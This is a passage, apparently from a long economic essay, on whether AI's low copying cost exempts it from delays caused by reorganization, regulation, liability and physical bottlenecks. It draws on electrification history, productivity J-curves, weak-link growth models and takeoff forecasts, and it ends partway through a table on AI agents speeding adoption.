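*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) supports that distinction. It compared predictions by Americans of that period with what later happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on track to. Like Hinton's, the predictions were significantly less accurate about the effects of technology than about the technology itself. Wise also found that technical expertise made little difference to accuracy. Because the forecasts predate digital computers, the study can't test whether cheap copying narrows that gap between predicting a technology and predicting its effects.

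## Why do organizations and regulation delay the gains from cheap software?

Electric motors, which spread through American factories during the half-century that Wise studied, are a well-documented case of a technology that worked long before it brought large gains. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, David (2000) restates his 1990 argument that factories gained little from electricity until their owners reorganized them around it, and that offices were going through something similar with computers. If he is right, cheaper motors would have shortened the delay only a little.

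### From one large motor to many small ones

In a nineteenth-century factory, a single steam engine or water wheel turned long iron shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. According to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, the shafts turned all day however few machines were in use, and a broken shaft stopped work in a whole room.

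Manufacturers probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883. Most early adopters replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept everything else. At a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old system of shafts and belts. During the 1890s, some factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. Unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor, became common only in the twentieth century.

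| Year | Electric motors' share of the power driving US factory machinery |
|---|---|
| 1889 | under 0.5% |
| 1899 | about 5% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | about 55% |
| 1929 | 78% |

The 1919 share follows from horsepower figures that Atack and Bateman, in *Power in manufacturing*, compiled, and the others come from David and Devine.

Cheaper power can't explain much of the eventual gain. According to Devine, energy was only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of a factory's product. Giving each group of machines its own motor typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%, which lowered total costs by less than 1%.

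The larger gain came from changing the factory's layout. Without shafts overhead, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials traveled shorter distances, and cranes could move through the space where the belts had been. The US Government Printing Office found room for 40 more presses in the same building. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarized reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20% or 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. Those manufacturers had chosen electricity and were describing it to other engineers, so their reports probably overrepresent successes.

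Most factories still delayed switching to unit drive, partly because it was expensive. Individual motors needed five to seven times the total capacity of a shared motor, because each had to handle its own machine's peak load, while a shared motor had to handle only the group's average load. Owners whose shafts still worked also had little reason to replace them, and a better layout often required a different building. Devine learned of a shoe factory in Maine that ran its machines from a motor-driven shaft until 1962.

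Part of the delay in electrification came from the power supply, which supports the exemption claim. David notes that the main components of a general electricity network were in place only around 1902, and that the real price of power fell by just 1.3% a year in the decade before that and by almost 7% a year afterward. Software can use the existing network, so a forecaster can leave out this part of the delay, except for the time needed to build the chips and power stations that AI requires.

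The productivity gains came in the 1920s. By Devine's figures, output per hour in manufacturing rose 12% between 1909 and 1919, then 72% between 1919 and 1929. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for forty years, rose by about half. David found that this increase in productivity was strongly associated with the spread of unit drive. Factories changed in other ways during the 1920s, so electricity doesn't explain all of the increase, but the timing is hard to explain by the price of power alone.

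### Computers as terminals

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." This puzzle, which became known as the Solow paradox, lasted well into the 1990s. David reports that US labor productivity grew by only 0.83% a year between 1988 and 1996, more than two percentage points slower than in the 1950s and 1960s.

One explanation, discussed in *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999), is that computers were too small a share of the country's equipment to have much effect overall. David cites figures that support this. Computers provided about 0.6% of the services that businesses got from their equipment in 1979 and 4.9% in 1985, so when Solow made his remark, computers were about as widespread in offices as electric power had been in factories in 1900.

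David adds that firms used their computers in ways that left the work unchanged. Many companies in the 1980s set up personal computers to imitate the simple terminals of their old mainframe, much as a mill connected its new motor to the old shafts. Other employees used them to produce better-looking reports. Managers began with the uses that required the least reorganization, and these did little for the productivity of a whole department. Growth picked up in the late 1990s, when companies were starting to link their computers into networks and redesign work around them.

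Triplett also made an objection that resembles the exemption claim. He argued that computer prices were falling so much faster than electricity prices had that the timetable of electrification was a poor guide for computers. David replied that the real price of computer services fell by 7.9% a year between 1987 and 1993, not much faster than the 7.0% a year for electricity between 1899 and 1948. This reply is weak, because the periods are so different and Triplett thought the figure for computers was too low. David's better reply was that the speed of the change depended on how hard it was to alter everything around the new machine, and a lower price does little to make that easier. An office that received its computers free in 1985 would still have had to decide which forms, approvals and jobs it no longer needed.

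He also warned against using electrification to predict how long other technologies will take, since the path of any new technology depends on decisions that firms and governments have yet to make. The history supports adding some delay to a forecast for AI, but not the forty years that factories took.

### Why productivity can dip first

Reorganization takes labor away from producing goods, and statisticians mostly don't count the result as an investment. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) shows how this distorts productivity figures for a general-purpose technology, meaning one that is used across most of the economy and prompts further inventions. The national accounts record an asset when a firm buys a machine, but if its employees spend a year cleaning up data, learning new methods and redesigning their jobs, the accounts show only the same hours of work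 and fewer goods. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first, then too high once the unrecorded investment starts to raise output.

In this example, a firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 of goods a year. In year 2 it assigns ten of them to reorganize its work around AI. They create know-how worth $1 million, the value of the goods they would otherwise have produced. The know-how never wears out, and every $1 million of it adds $200,000 a year to output, starting the following year.

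| Year | Workers reorganizing | Goods produced | Goods plus new know-how |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $10.0 million | $10.0 million |
| 2 | 10 | $9.0 million | $10.0 million |
| 3 | 10 | $9.2 million | $10.2 million |
| 4 | 5 | $9.9 million | $10.4 million |
| 5 | 0 | $10.5 million | $10.5 million |
| 6 | 0 | $10.5 million | $10.5 million |

A statistician who sees only the goods concludes that productivity fell by 10% in year 2, though the firm was producing something else. Between years 3 and 5, measured productivity rises by 14%, while the complete figures rise by 3%. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs in the shape of a J.

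The firm gives up $1.9 million of goods in years 2 to 4 and gains $500,000 a year after that, so it doesn't break even until year 8. Getting the AI for free wouldn't shorten the wait, because the investment in this calculation consists entirely of employees' time.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure after adjusting for hidden investment related to computers and software. The adjustment relies on share prices. If investors value a company at far more than its recorded assets, the method attributes part of the difference to know-how. In a research brief also titled *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019) cite earlier research that found a dollar of computer equipment could be associated with as much as $11 of market value, with a wide margin of error. If investors were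 too optimistic, or were paying for a company's market power, the hidden investment is smaller than estimated.

A J-curve can also be used to excuse a technology that never produces gains, because in the early years it looks the same as one that will. The theory can be tested only when investment slows and the gains should appear. Not all hidden investment produces a J-curve. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found almost no J-curve for research and development, because firms had invested in it at a steady rate for decades, so the unrecorded costs and benefits roughly canceled out.

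Direct evidence from factories suggests that part of the early loss is real. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) combined Census Bureau surveys covering 2017 and 2021 with records of what manufacturers produced. The AI they studied predates chatbots and includes machine vision, which inspects products for defects. Among otherwise similar plants, those that used one standard deviation more AI had 1.3% lower total factor productivity. Plants that used AI also held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and shed workers, all signs of disruption. A method meant to isolate cause and effect gave a loss of 44%, but only for plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on whether they had people with AI skills, and McElheran and colleagues don't consider that figure typical.

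Over the following years, the early adopters grew faster on average. That comparison includes only those that survived, so it overstates the gains a manager could have expected at the start.

The losses were concentrated in older plants, and about half of the losses accompanied a decline in management routines that had worked well, such as regular reviews of production problems. Using a chatbot to draft letters disrupts work much less than putting AI on a production line, so office workers may see a smaller dip. But a firm that avoids the dip by changing nothing also gives up the gains from reorganization. That may be one reason so few executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey had noticed any effect.

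### Approval, licenses and blame

A firm can decide to reorganize itself, but it needs outside permission to practice medicine. Regulation slows AI in at least three ways, and the low cost of copying software has little effect on any of them.

Approval requires evidence, and some evidence takes time to collect. Suppose a company builds a program that predicts whether a cancer will return within five years. If old patient records are good enough, the company can test the program in weeks. If the regulator wants to know whether patients do better when doctors follow the program's advice, someone has to treat new patients and follow them for five years, however cheaply the company can copy the program. Such delays can be worthwhile, since some of the programs that regulators hold back would have harmed people.

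Professional licensing rules limit how much work AI can complete without a person. If the law requires a doctor to sign every scan report, and a doctor can check 20 an hour, a clinic with one doctor finishes 20 reports an hour even if its software drafts 2,000. The clinic can hire more doctors, but then its costs rise with its output. A rule that let software sign the simplest reports would help the clinic more than a cheaper model would.

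Liability can make free software too expensive to use. Suppose AI saves a doctor $40 worth of time per patient, but relying on it leads to one extra lawsuit per 10,000 patients, at a cost of $600,000. The expected cost is $60 per patient, so the doctor refuses to use it. She might refuse even if the AI made fewer mistakes overall than she does, because a court may treat an error more harshly if she made it by following a machine than if she made it by following normal practice. The incentive can reverse once most doctors use a tool, because a doctor who ignores it and misses a tumor may then have trouble defending herself.

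American doctors' use of chatbots fits this account. In American Medical Association surveys that AI as Normal Technology cites, 11% of doctors reported using AI for help with a diagnosis in 2023 and 12% in 2024. ChatGPT's user numbers roughly tripled during 2024, and any doctor with a phone could have used it. Narayanan and Kapoor list malpractice liability, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices among the barriers to irresponsible use. The surveys don't show how much each barrier mattered, though, and some doctors may have found the answers unhelpful. The figures also predate much better models. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it reasonable to ask a chatbot for a second opinion, because even unreliable AI can help catch errors. Doctors take on less risk when they use AI to check their own conclusions than when they let it decide, so liability should delay the second use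 for longer.

AI can also speed up a step that wasn't causing the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this happens often, because earlier technology has already sped up the steps that software handles well, while regulation and other outside constraints hold back the rest. Suppose a lawsuit takes 600 days. The lawyers spend 60 of those days writing and the rest waiting for hearings, witnesses and rulings. An AI system that does 90% of the writing saves 54 days, so the client gets a verdict only 9% sooner.

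The client may gain even less than that, because if one side uses its spare time to file more motions, the other side has to answer them and the judge has to read them all. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such arms races to absorb much of AI's benefit in legal services and scientific research. Their point applies less well to people who can't afford a lawyer. A tenant who gets a competent letter to her landlord for a few cents benefits without any court having to work faster.

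### Firms that reorganized before AI arrived

If reorganization causes much of the delay, firms that have already done some of it should adopt AI sooner. Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, tested this by looking at remote work in US job advertisements. During the pandemic, some firms had to offer remote work because they were competing for workers with employers that did. Schubert used this pressure to separate the effect of remote work from a firm's general enthusiasm for technology. When the share of remote jobs in a firm's advertisements in 2021 and 2022 was 10 percentage points higher, the share mentioning generative AI in 2023 and 2024 was 0.4 points higher. Between occupations within the same firm, the difference was 0.7 points.

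Remote work had pushed firms to hire people with technical and managerial skills, and executives told investors about spending on cloud systems, data and security that later helped with AI. But the effect was larger in firms that ordered employees back to the office, which suggests that some turned to AI because remote work had gone badly. Job advertisements also miss employees who start using AI on their own, so the study measures a firm's official plans better than its actual use.

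A company's gains from AI also depend on preparation outside the company. Zeng, Wang and Sun (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity*, studied Chinese listed companies from 2016 to 2022 and used patents to measure how far each technical field had already combined with AI. Companies with strong AI capabilities gained more productivity in fields that had combined further with AI. The difference came mainly from progress in the field as a whole, especially academic research, and much less from companies moving into better-prepared fields. A company in a poorly prepared field may therefore have to wait for other people's work, however much AI it buys. Early drug discovery projects, for instance, struggled because biological data were scattered or inaccessible.

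These studies also give the exemption claim some support. AI now benefits from years of spending on cloud systems and digital records, much as phones and home internet connections helped chatbots spread. A forecaster who assumed the same delay for a well-prepared bank as for a firm that still keeps paper files would be too pessimistic about the bank.

### New firms with nothing to reorganize

The most serious objection to this section's account of delay is that, although reorganization is hard, old firms may not have to change at all. A new company can design every job around AI from its first day, undercut its older rivals and take their customers. The economy would then reorganize as new firms replaced old ones, and the habits of existing firms would matter only to their owners.

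New factories could have done the same thing during electrification, and some did. A textile mill built in South Carolina in 1893 had separate motors for groups of machines from the start. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company opened a Connecticut plant with six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been very awkward to power with shafts. But in 1909 motors still supplied only a quarter of factory power nationwide. Old factories survive because their owners have already paid for them and can keep running them as long as sales cover wages, materials and repairs. Builders of new factories also had to work out what a good electric factory looked like, and many early ones still used shafts.

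A software company should be able to grow faster because it doesn't have to build a factory. Digital products can also replace one another very quickly. According to David, personal computers drove out machines built only for word processing within a few years in the mid-1980s. But the new computers did little to change how offices worked, and secretaries kept the same jobs and bosses.

Online courses are a less encouraging precedent for entrants. The companies that offered them had no campuses or traditions to overcome, yet they ended up helping universities sell degrees, because students wanted a credential that employers recognized and universities already had the right to grant one.

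Evidence on AI itself is limited and mixed. McElheran and colleagues found that young firms, especially startups that planned to grow quickly, suffered smaller losses from AI than old ones. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use went with about 2% more growth in output per worker between 2017 and 2021. A gap that small won't drive older competitors out of business. Large firms also have advantages, since they are more likely to use AI, can spread the cost of training a system over more production, and appear to pass benefits from plants that use AI to those that don't. None of this measures how quickly companies built around today's AI agents are winning customers, and a firm that relies on agents may have a much larger cost advantage than a factory with machine vision had in 2021.

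How long replacement takes depends mainly on how much faster the new firms grow. If they start with 2% of a market and their sales grow 30% a year relative to the older firms' sales, they need about 15 years to reach half the market. If their relative sales double every year, they need less than six. Growth that fast is plausible for a product that customers can try in an afternoon and drop the next day. It is much less plausible for a new hospital, insurer or bank, which needs the same licenses as an old one and has to persuade people to trust it with their health or savings.

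The objection that software's low marginal cost exempts AI from real-world friction is strongest for AI companies, which are young, use AI heavily and don't need a medical board's approval to change how they do research.

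## How much can the economy grow if only digital work becomes cheap?

If every firm, hospital and court reorganized around AI tomorrow, with no retraining, licenses or lawsuits in the way, AI would do all the digital work it could at almost no cost. Output would rise, but plumbers, nurses and cranes would work no faster than before. How much this limits growth depends on how much of the economy becomes cheap and how well the cheap work can replace the rest.

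### When can cheap work replace expensive work?

A builder needs both drawings and walls. If drawings become free, the builder can order more of them, but they won't replace any walls. By contrast, a firm that gets cheap video calls can use them to replace some of its flights.

Economists measure this difference with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). If one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, firms use about σ% more of it relative to the other. At σ = 0, they need the tasks in fixed proportions, like drawings and walls. At σ = 1, the share of their money they spend on each task stays the same when prices change. Above 1, they spend a growing share on whatever gets cheaper. When σ is well below 1, an expensive task can become a weak link, which limits total output however cheap the other tasks become.

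A common production function, which shows how tasks combine into output, is

output = ( Σ wᵢ^(1/σ) × xᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) )^(σ/(σ−1))

where xᵢ is the amount of task i that people or machines do, and wᵢ is the task's share of total costs at the start. The effect of free tasks is easier to see from the cost of one unit of output. If firms always choose the cheapest mix, and cᵢ is the current cost of task i as a fraction of its starting cost, then

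unit cost = ( Σ wᵢ × cᵢ^(1−σ) )^(1/(1−σ))

At the start every cᵢ is 1 and the shares add up to 1, so the unit cost is 1. Now let tasks that account for a share s of all costs become free, so that their cᵢ falls to 0. If σ is below 1, their terms disappear from the sum and the remaining shares add up to 1−s. The unit cost falls to (1−s)^(1/(1−σ)), and the same workers and machines can produce more by a factor of

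(1−s)^(−1/(1−σ))

| Share of costs that becomes free | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 times the output | 1.11 times | 1.67 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 1,024 times |

If σ = 0 and half of all costs disappear, the people who did the work that is now free can help with the rest, so the economy makes twice as much of everything. If σ = 0.5, firms can also replace some of the expensive work with free work, and output quadruples. The last column shows that the predicted gain becomes enormous as σ approaches 1, so a small error in estimating σ can change a forecast completely.

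Below σ = 1, the gain is finite because each further halving of the price of digital work cuts the unit cost by a smaller percentage. With σ = 0 and half of all costs in digital work, the first halving cuts the unit cost by 25%, the second by 17% and the third by 10%. At σ = 1, every halving cuts the unit cost by 29%, so output grows without limit as the price approaches zero. Above σ = 1, firms can make their products from digital tasks alone, so output again has no limit once those tasks are free.

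These are one-time gains, and the formula limits their size but not how long they take, which determines their effect on growth. A fourfold gain spread over 40 years adds about 3.5 percentage points a year to growth. Spread over eight years, it would double output every four years, which is fast enough for an economic takeoff by Christiano's definition.

### If the freed workers stay where they are

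The formula assumes that workers whose tasks become free move to other tasks and do them equally well. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, first assume the opposite, that the workers and machines in the remaining tasks get no help. The gain is then (1−s)^(−σ/(1−σ)), which is 1−s times the gain from the original formula.

On that assumption, free software would raise US GDP by about 2% if σ is 0.5, since software makes up about 2% of GDP. Jones and Tonetti also consider automating all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer, which they put at a third of GDP. If σ is 0.3, infinitely productive AI would raise GDP by slightly less than a fifth. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a similar result from a later article by Jones, a gain of 19% from replacing half of the economy's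 inputs. The same formula gives that gain if σ is 0.2.

If displaced workers can move to other jobs, the gain from automating a third of GDP rises from about 19% to 78%, and the gain from automating half rises from 19% to 138%. Most of the possible benefit therefore comes from the new work people do after AI takes over their old jobs. For example, a lawyer who becomes an electrician helps the economy build more houses, but she would add nothing by staying in law, because legal work is already free.

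The true figure should start near the lower estimate and move toward the higher one as people change jobs, though few lawyers would make equally good electricians. These moves would take time even if firms adopted AI instantly. The bottleneck formula doesn't replace the argument about friction, because how soon the economy gets most of the gain depends on how quickly people retrain.

### Weak links and a century of automation

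Jones and Tonetti use the same approach to forecast growth. In their model, people or machines can do each task, and firms automate a task once machines can do it more cheaply. Every task is essential, the set of tasks never changes, and σ is 0.3. Automation raises growth because it moves tasks from slowly improving workers to rapidly improving machines.

They base σ = 0.3 on research into how easily firms replace workers with equipment in general, where most estimates fall between 0.3 and 0.7. In their model, that measure must be higher than σ because it also includes the choice to automate more tasks. They also point to computers, where a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms should have spent a growing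 share of their money on it as it got cheaper.

This is good evidence that σ was below 1 for computers as firms used them in those decades, but weaker evidence about AI. A capable agent might replace the accountant who decides what to put in a spreadsheet, which the spreadsheet itself can't do. In the model, such an agent automates more tasks without changing σ, so a forecaster can accept the estimate of σ and still expect a much larger s.

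The forecasts depend heavily on how fast automation proceeds. Jones and Tonetti run one simulation in which AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than under constant growth. In the other simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Jones (2026) presented newer results for this case in a May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, with growth reaching about 13% a year by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. The model is no longer realistic by that point, but the result shows that weak links delay explosive growth without necessarily preventing it.

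The slower forecast depends on a fragile measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks and estimate when each was automated. Based on its answers, they estimate that the share of tasks done by machines rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. From this they infer that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation proceeded half as fast, that minimum drops to 0.1 points. They call the measurement heroic and label the paper preliminary.

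The model also favors slow growth by assuming a fixed set of tasks, so nobody can invent a product made entirely from cheap digital work that people would want instead of a larger house or another holiday. Jones and Tonetti tried a version with new kinds of goods and found that it was more complicated but gave many of the same predictions. Still, digital entertainment and companionship could absorb a good deal of spending that now goes to physical things.

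*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to weak links. Economists see them as serious constraints on growth, while many AI researchers expect AI to take over the remaining tasks too. In the model, both positions are forecasts of s.

### Housing, energy, transport and health

In *Heretical thoughts on AI*, published in early 2023, the economist Eli Dourado made a version of the bottleneck argument without equations. He went through the economy one large industry at a time and asked what holds each one back.

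In big cities, housing is expensive mainly because local rules limit what people may build. AI can draw up plans and fill in applications, but residents can still vote to keep those limits. Cheaper design may not even make homes cheaper. If the rules allow only 1,000 new apartments a year and buyers compete for them, landowners can charge more for building plots when design costs fall.

Energy companies already use software to find oil and gas and to design turbines, and AI could help discover better battery materials. Dourado worries about what happens afterward, because a solar farm, power line or mine can face years of permits, public opposition and lawsuits. In transport, he notes that the US government resisted cutting freight train crews by even one person, and that supersonic flight over land had been illegal for 50 years, a barrier that better aircraft design software would not remove.

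For health, the main obstacle he describes is the clinical trial, whose cost he says had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient. If companies can afford to test only ten drugs, AI that designs a thousand promising ones in a day doesn't help much, but it can help by choosing the ten better. Suppose one in ten drugs that enter trials works. If AI raised that to two in ten, companies would need half as many trials per successful drug, although each trial would still take as long. In practice, a σ above zero means that digital work can reduce how much of a scarce input is needed, even when it can't replace that input.

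Dourado expected AI to transform media, where nobody needs a permit, but put media at only about 2% of the world economy. With σ = 0.5, making all media free would raise output by about 4%, even if everyone who works in media found an equally productive job elsewhere.

Most of the obstacles Dourado describes are political rather than physical. A legislature could legalize taller buildings in a week, and AI might make the economic cost of refusing more obvious. But after the rules changed, people would still have to pour the concrete and string the power lines, which takes longer. Dourado also admits he has misjudged technology before. As a teenager in the late 1990s, he watched a jerky video over a dial-up connection and concluded that online video would never work. He adds that he would have been right to predict that it wouldn't noticeably raise economic growth.

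### Why the slow part of the economy grows

When one part of the economy becomes more productive, it often ends up as a smaller part of total spending. Economists call this cost disease. A nurse takes as long to wash a patient as she did fifty years ago, but the hospital has to pay her enough to keep her from taking a job in an industry where productivity has risen. Nursing therefore gets more expensive compared with manufactured goods, and because people still need it, its share of spending tends to rise.

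In this example, a household spends $50 on digital services and $50 on physical ones, and always wants them in the same proportions. If the digital services become ten times cheaper, the same purchases cost $55, so the household can afford 82% more of everything. Digital services now make up only 9% of its spending, so if they become ten times cheaper again, the original purchases cost $50.50 and the household gains only another 9%.

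In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) bases much of his case for a gradual takeoff on this process. He argues that a large part of American GDP comes from inefficient, slow-moving sectors that the government runs or subsidizes, and that they won't adopt AI quickly or use it well. Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025) quotes him extending the point to other limits, such as energy, regulation and data. He says these limits hold the economy back more as AI becomes stronger.

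Cowen combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is cost disease, which follows from σ being below 1 and would occur even if every office adopted AI overnight. The second is that hospitals, schools and government agencies will adopt AI slowly. If he is wrong about the second, the slow sectors would shrink, because hospitals also do a lot of digital work, such as scheduling appointments, writing notes and arguing with insurers. A forecaster who puts all of health care in the slow part of the economy will make s too small.

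American economic history fits cost disease well, though it doesn't prove it. Conversable Economist notes that average income has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, through electrification, cars, antibiotics and the internet. Computing power has become roughly 100 million times cheaper since the early 1970s, yet the growth trend hasn't changed. One possible explanation is that growth would have slowed without these inventions. If so, AI could be as important as electricity and still only keep growth at 2%.

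### How takeoff models handle it

Models built to study takeoff often include bottlenecks too. Tom Davidson published a widely used one, the compute-centric model, in 2023 while at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It starts from the computing power used to train and run AI, estimates what share of cognitive tasks AI can do, and combines the tasks with a σ below 1. Davidson assumes that bottlenecks limit GDP more than research, so AI can speed up research considerably before it has a comparable effect on the rest of the economy.

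The model's assumptions about adoption are much less cautious. It treats AI as ready for a task once a firm could profitably hand the task over with less than a year of engineering and reorganization. AI then takes over as soon as enough computing power is available. These assumptions leave out longer reorganizations, licensing, liability, public opposition and the time displaced workers need to find other jobs. Including those delays would push back the model's GDP forecasts more than its forecasts of AI capability, because most of the delays affect AI's customers, not its developers.

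*GATE* (2025), a later model from Epoch AI, includes the extra cost of expanding the stock of machines and chips quickly. That covers some of the friction in construction.

The most explicit treatment of adoption comes from an economic model that Jones helped to build. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by the Anthropic Institute, estimate the effects of AI up to 2030. They set σ at 0.5, make only cognitive work cheaper, and limit how fast the supply of machines and buildings can grow. In their middle scenario, AI's direct effect on productivity in 2030 is

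0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 3%

Labor's share of income is 0.6. AI can help with 30% of workers' tasks, people use it 40% of the times they perform those tasks, and each use cuts the task's cost by 0.45 log points, or about 36%. Multiplying 0.6, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.45 gives about 3%. GDP rises by more than that, to 8.3% above its path without AI, because firms also invest in more equipment.

The 40% represents adoption. If people used AI every time it could already help, the direct effect would be 2.5 times as large, or about 8%. The exemption claim amounts to assuming full adoption, but even then the gain would be far less than a doubling of output.

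The results depend heavily on the assumptions about AI. In the modest scenario, GDP is 1.6% higher by 2030. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, GDP is 32% higher, and the economy is growing by 15% a year. That is close to the 19% a year in Christiano's slow takeoff, even though this model includes bottlenecks and assumes no progress in robotics. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in the extreme scenario, partly because it takes time to move into other occupations. Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the scenarios, so the 15% is evidence of how much growth is possible with bottlenecks, not a forecast.

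### Can growth explode anyway?

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, review the arguments for and against the view that AI could cause explosive growth, which they define as world output rising by more than 30% a year. They conclude that bottlenecks don't decisively rule it out, and put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

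Their case begins with the number of workers. A country can't double its human workforce in a year, but a company that has AI able to replace workers can build more of it with its profits. The extra workers produce more output, which pays for still more workers. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that this loop alone could produce growth of more than 30% a year if the hardware to replace one average worker costs no more than

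$150,000 × (share of output invested)^(10/7)

With 20% of output invested, the limit is about $15,000. They estimate that enough hardware would cost roughly the same if AI software could match the efficiency of the human brain. They find that delays of a few years between investment and results reduce growth only slightly.

They also allow for inputs that nobody can produce, such as land. Doubling every machine and AI worker would then less than double output, because the amount of land stays the same, but new ideas can make up the difference by getting more out of each acre. They calculate that growth can still accelerate if fixed inputs account for up to about 32% of production, based on an estimate of how much harder new ideas become to find over time.

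Both calculations assume σ = 1 between the main inputs, so land that accounts for 10% of production keeps that share however scarce it becomes compared with machines. If σ is below 1, land's share rises as everything else becomes plentiful, and the 32% limit no longer supports the result. The real disagreement between the review and the weak-link models is over σ, and the evidence is thin on both sides because no economy has ever had a nearly unlimited supply of workers and a fixed supply of land.

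Erdil and Besiroglu fairly complain that their opponents often say energy or land will hold back growth without saying at what level. A bottleneck that stops the economy after it has grown twentyfold would not prevent a takeoff. They acknowledge that land, energy and capital are reasons to avoid high confidence. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes recent work in which output can grow toward infinity despite bottlenecks if automation spreads across tasks fast enough.

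None of this supports a forecast in which only digital work becomes cheap. Erdil and Besiroglu's conclusion is about AI that can replace people in most or all kinds of work, including bricklaying and nursing.

### Robots as a way past the limit

Supporters of a fast takeoff reply that physical work won't stay expensive. Once AI can do engineers' work, it can design better robots, and the robots can do the building, nursing and repairs. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on a personal blog, makes this case against Jones. The blogger expects robots to match a typical person at general labor around the end of this decade, and economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. He attributes nearly all of his disagreement with Jones to when such robots will arrive.

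The reply is economically sound. If robots could do physical work cheaply, s would rise from the digital share of the economy toward 100%, and the gain in output rises steeply as s gets close to 100%. With σ = 0.5, freeing 50% of costs multiplies output by 4, freeing 90% multiplies it by 100, and freeing 95% multiplies it by 400. This explains why Jones argues that growth speeds up substantially only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links. If robots could do only half of all physical work, the other half would still limit output.

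Such robots need software that can cope with an unfamiliar kitchen or a half-demolished wall, and hands precise and durable enough to work there every day. In mid-2026, neither was finished. Bayesian Investor describes the software as incomplete, though able to learn, and sees ordinary hardware engineering as the main constraint. Industrial robots have long welded and painted cars, but those are repetitive jobs in a place designed for the machine. Jones cites self-driving cars as a warning, because their development has taken more than 20 years since a 2005 desert race for driverless vehicles. Bayesian Investor replies that progress on cognitive tasks has recently been much faster and will carry over to physical ones. His evidence is mostly about cognitive tasks, so it supports the claim of faster progress better than the claim that this progress will carry over.

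Someone also has to manufacture the robots, and the economics of software don't apply to manufacturing. An engineer can copy a new skill to every robot overnight, but each additional robot needs motors, metal and a place on an assembly line. A robot could still be cheap to use. One that costs $30,000 and works 5,000 hours a year for five years costs $1.20 an hour, or $2.40 if repairs and electricity cost as much as the robot itself.

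Building enough robots is the harder problem. Twenty million robots would work as many hours as 50 million full-time employees, about 30% of the US labor force. If factories built 100,000 in the first year and doubled production every year after that, the total would reach 20 million in the eighth year. Robots that build robots might shorten this, but the first factories would still need sites, machine tools, power and permits like any others.

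Growth will stay limited unless physical work also becomes cheap everywhere it is essential. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that even with unlimited computing power, the economy still needs human workers if one essential physical task can't be automated. Jones and Tonetti suggest candidates such as calming a confused patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires. He thinks growth will then be limited by things like energy, which robots could expand only by building more power stations.

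## Can AI shorten these delays, or take off without wide adoption?

So far, people have done most of the work of adopting AI, such as connecting it to company records and training staff. If AI could do this work, much of the delay might disappear. If AI companies can use AI to build better AI, its capabilities could take off before most hospitals and factories have changed anything. These are the two best arguments that AI is exempt from forecast errors caused by real-world friction, and neither depends on AI being as cheap to copy as an app.

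Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, joined the two arguments in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) quotes the central passage, in which Aschenbrenner accepts that robotics may take longer and that regulation could easily slow the spread of AI in medicine and law. But he thinks automating AI research would be enough, because the automated engineers would solve all the remaining bottlenecks. He writes that millions of these engineers could plausibly make ten years of algorithmic progress in a year or less.

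### AI that does the work of adoption

An insurer that wants AI to process claims could have an AI agent install the system. The agent could read the manual for the insurer's twenty-year-old database, write the code that connects to it, run tests on past claims and answer employees' questions at any hour. Once one agent has learned to work with that database, the developer can transfer what it learned to every other copy, whereas a human consultant has to teach colleagues one at a time.

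The table shows how much time this might save. The numbers are assumptions.

| Step | Weeks without agents | Weeks with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting the AI to old databases | 16 | 2 |
| Testing it on past claims | 8 | 2 |
| Training staff and changing their jobs | 12 | 8 |
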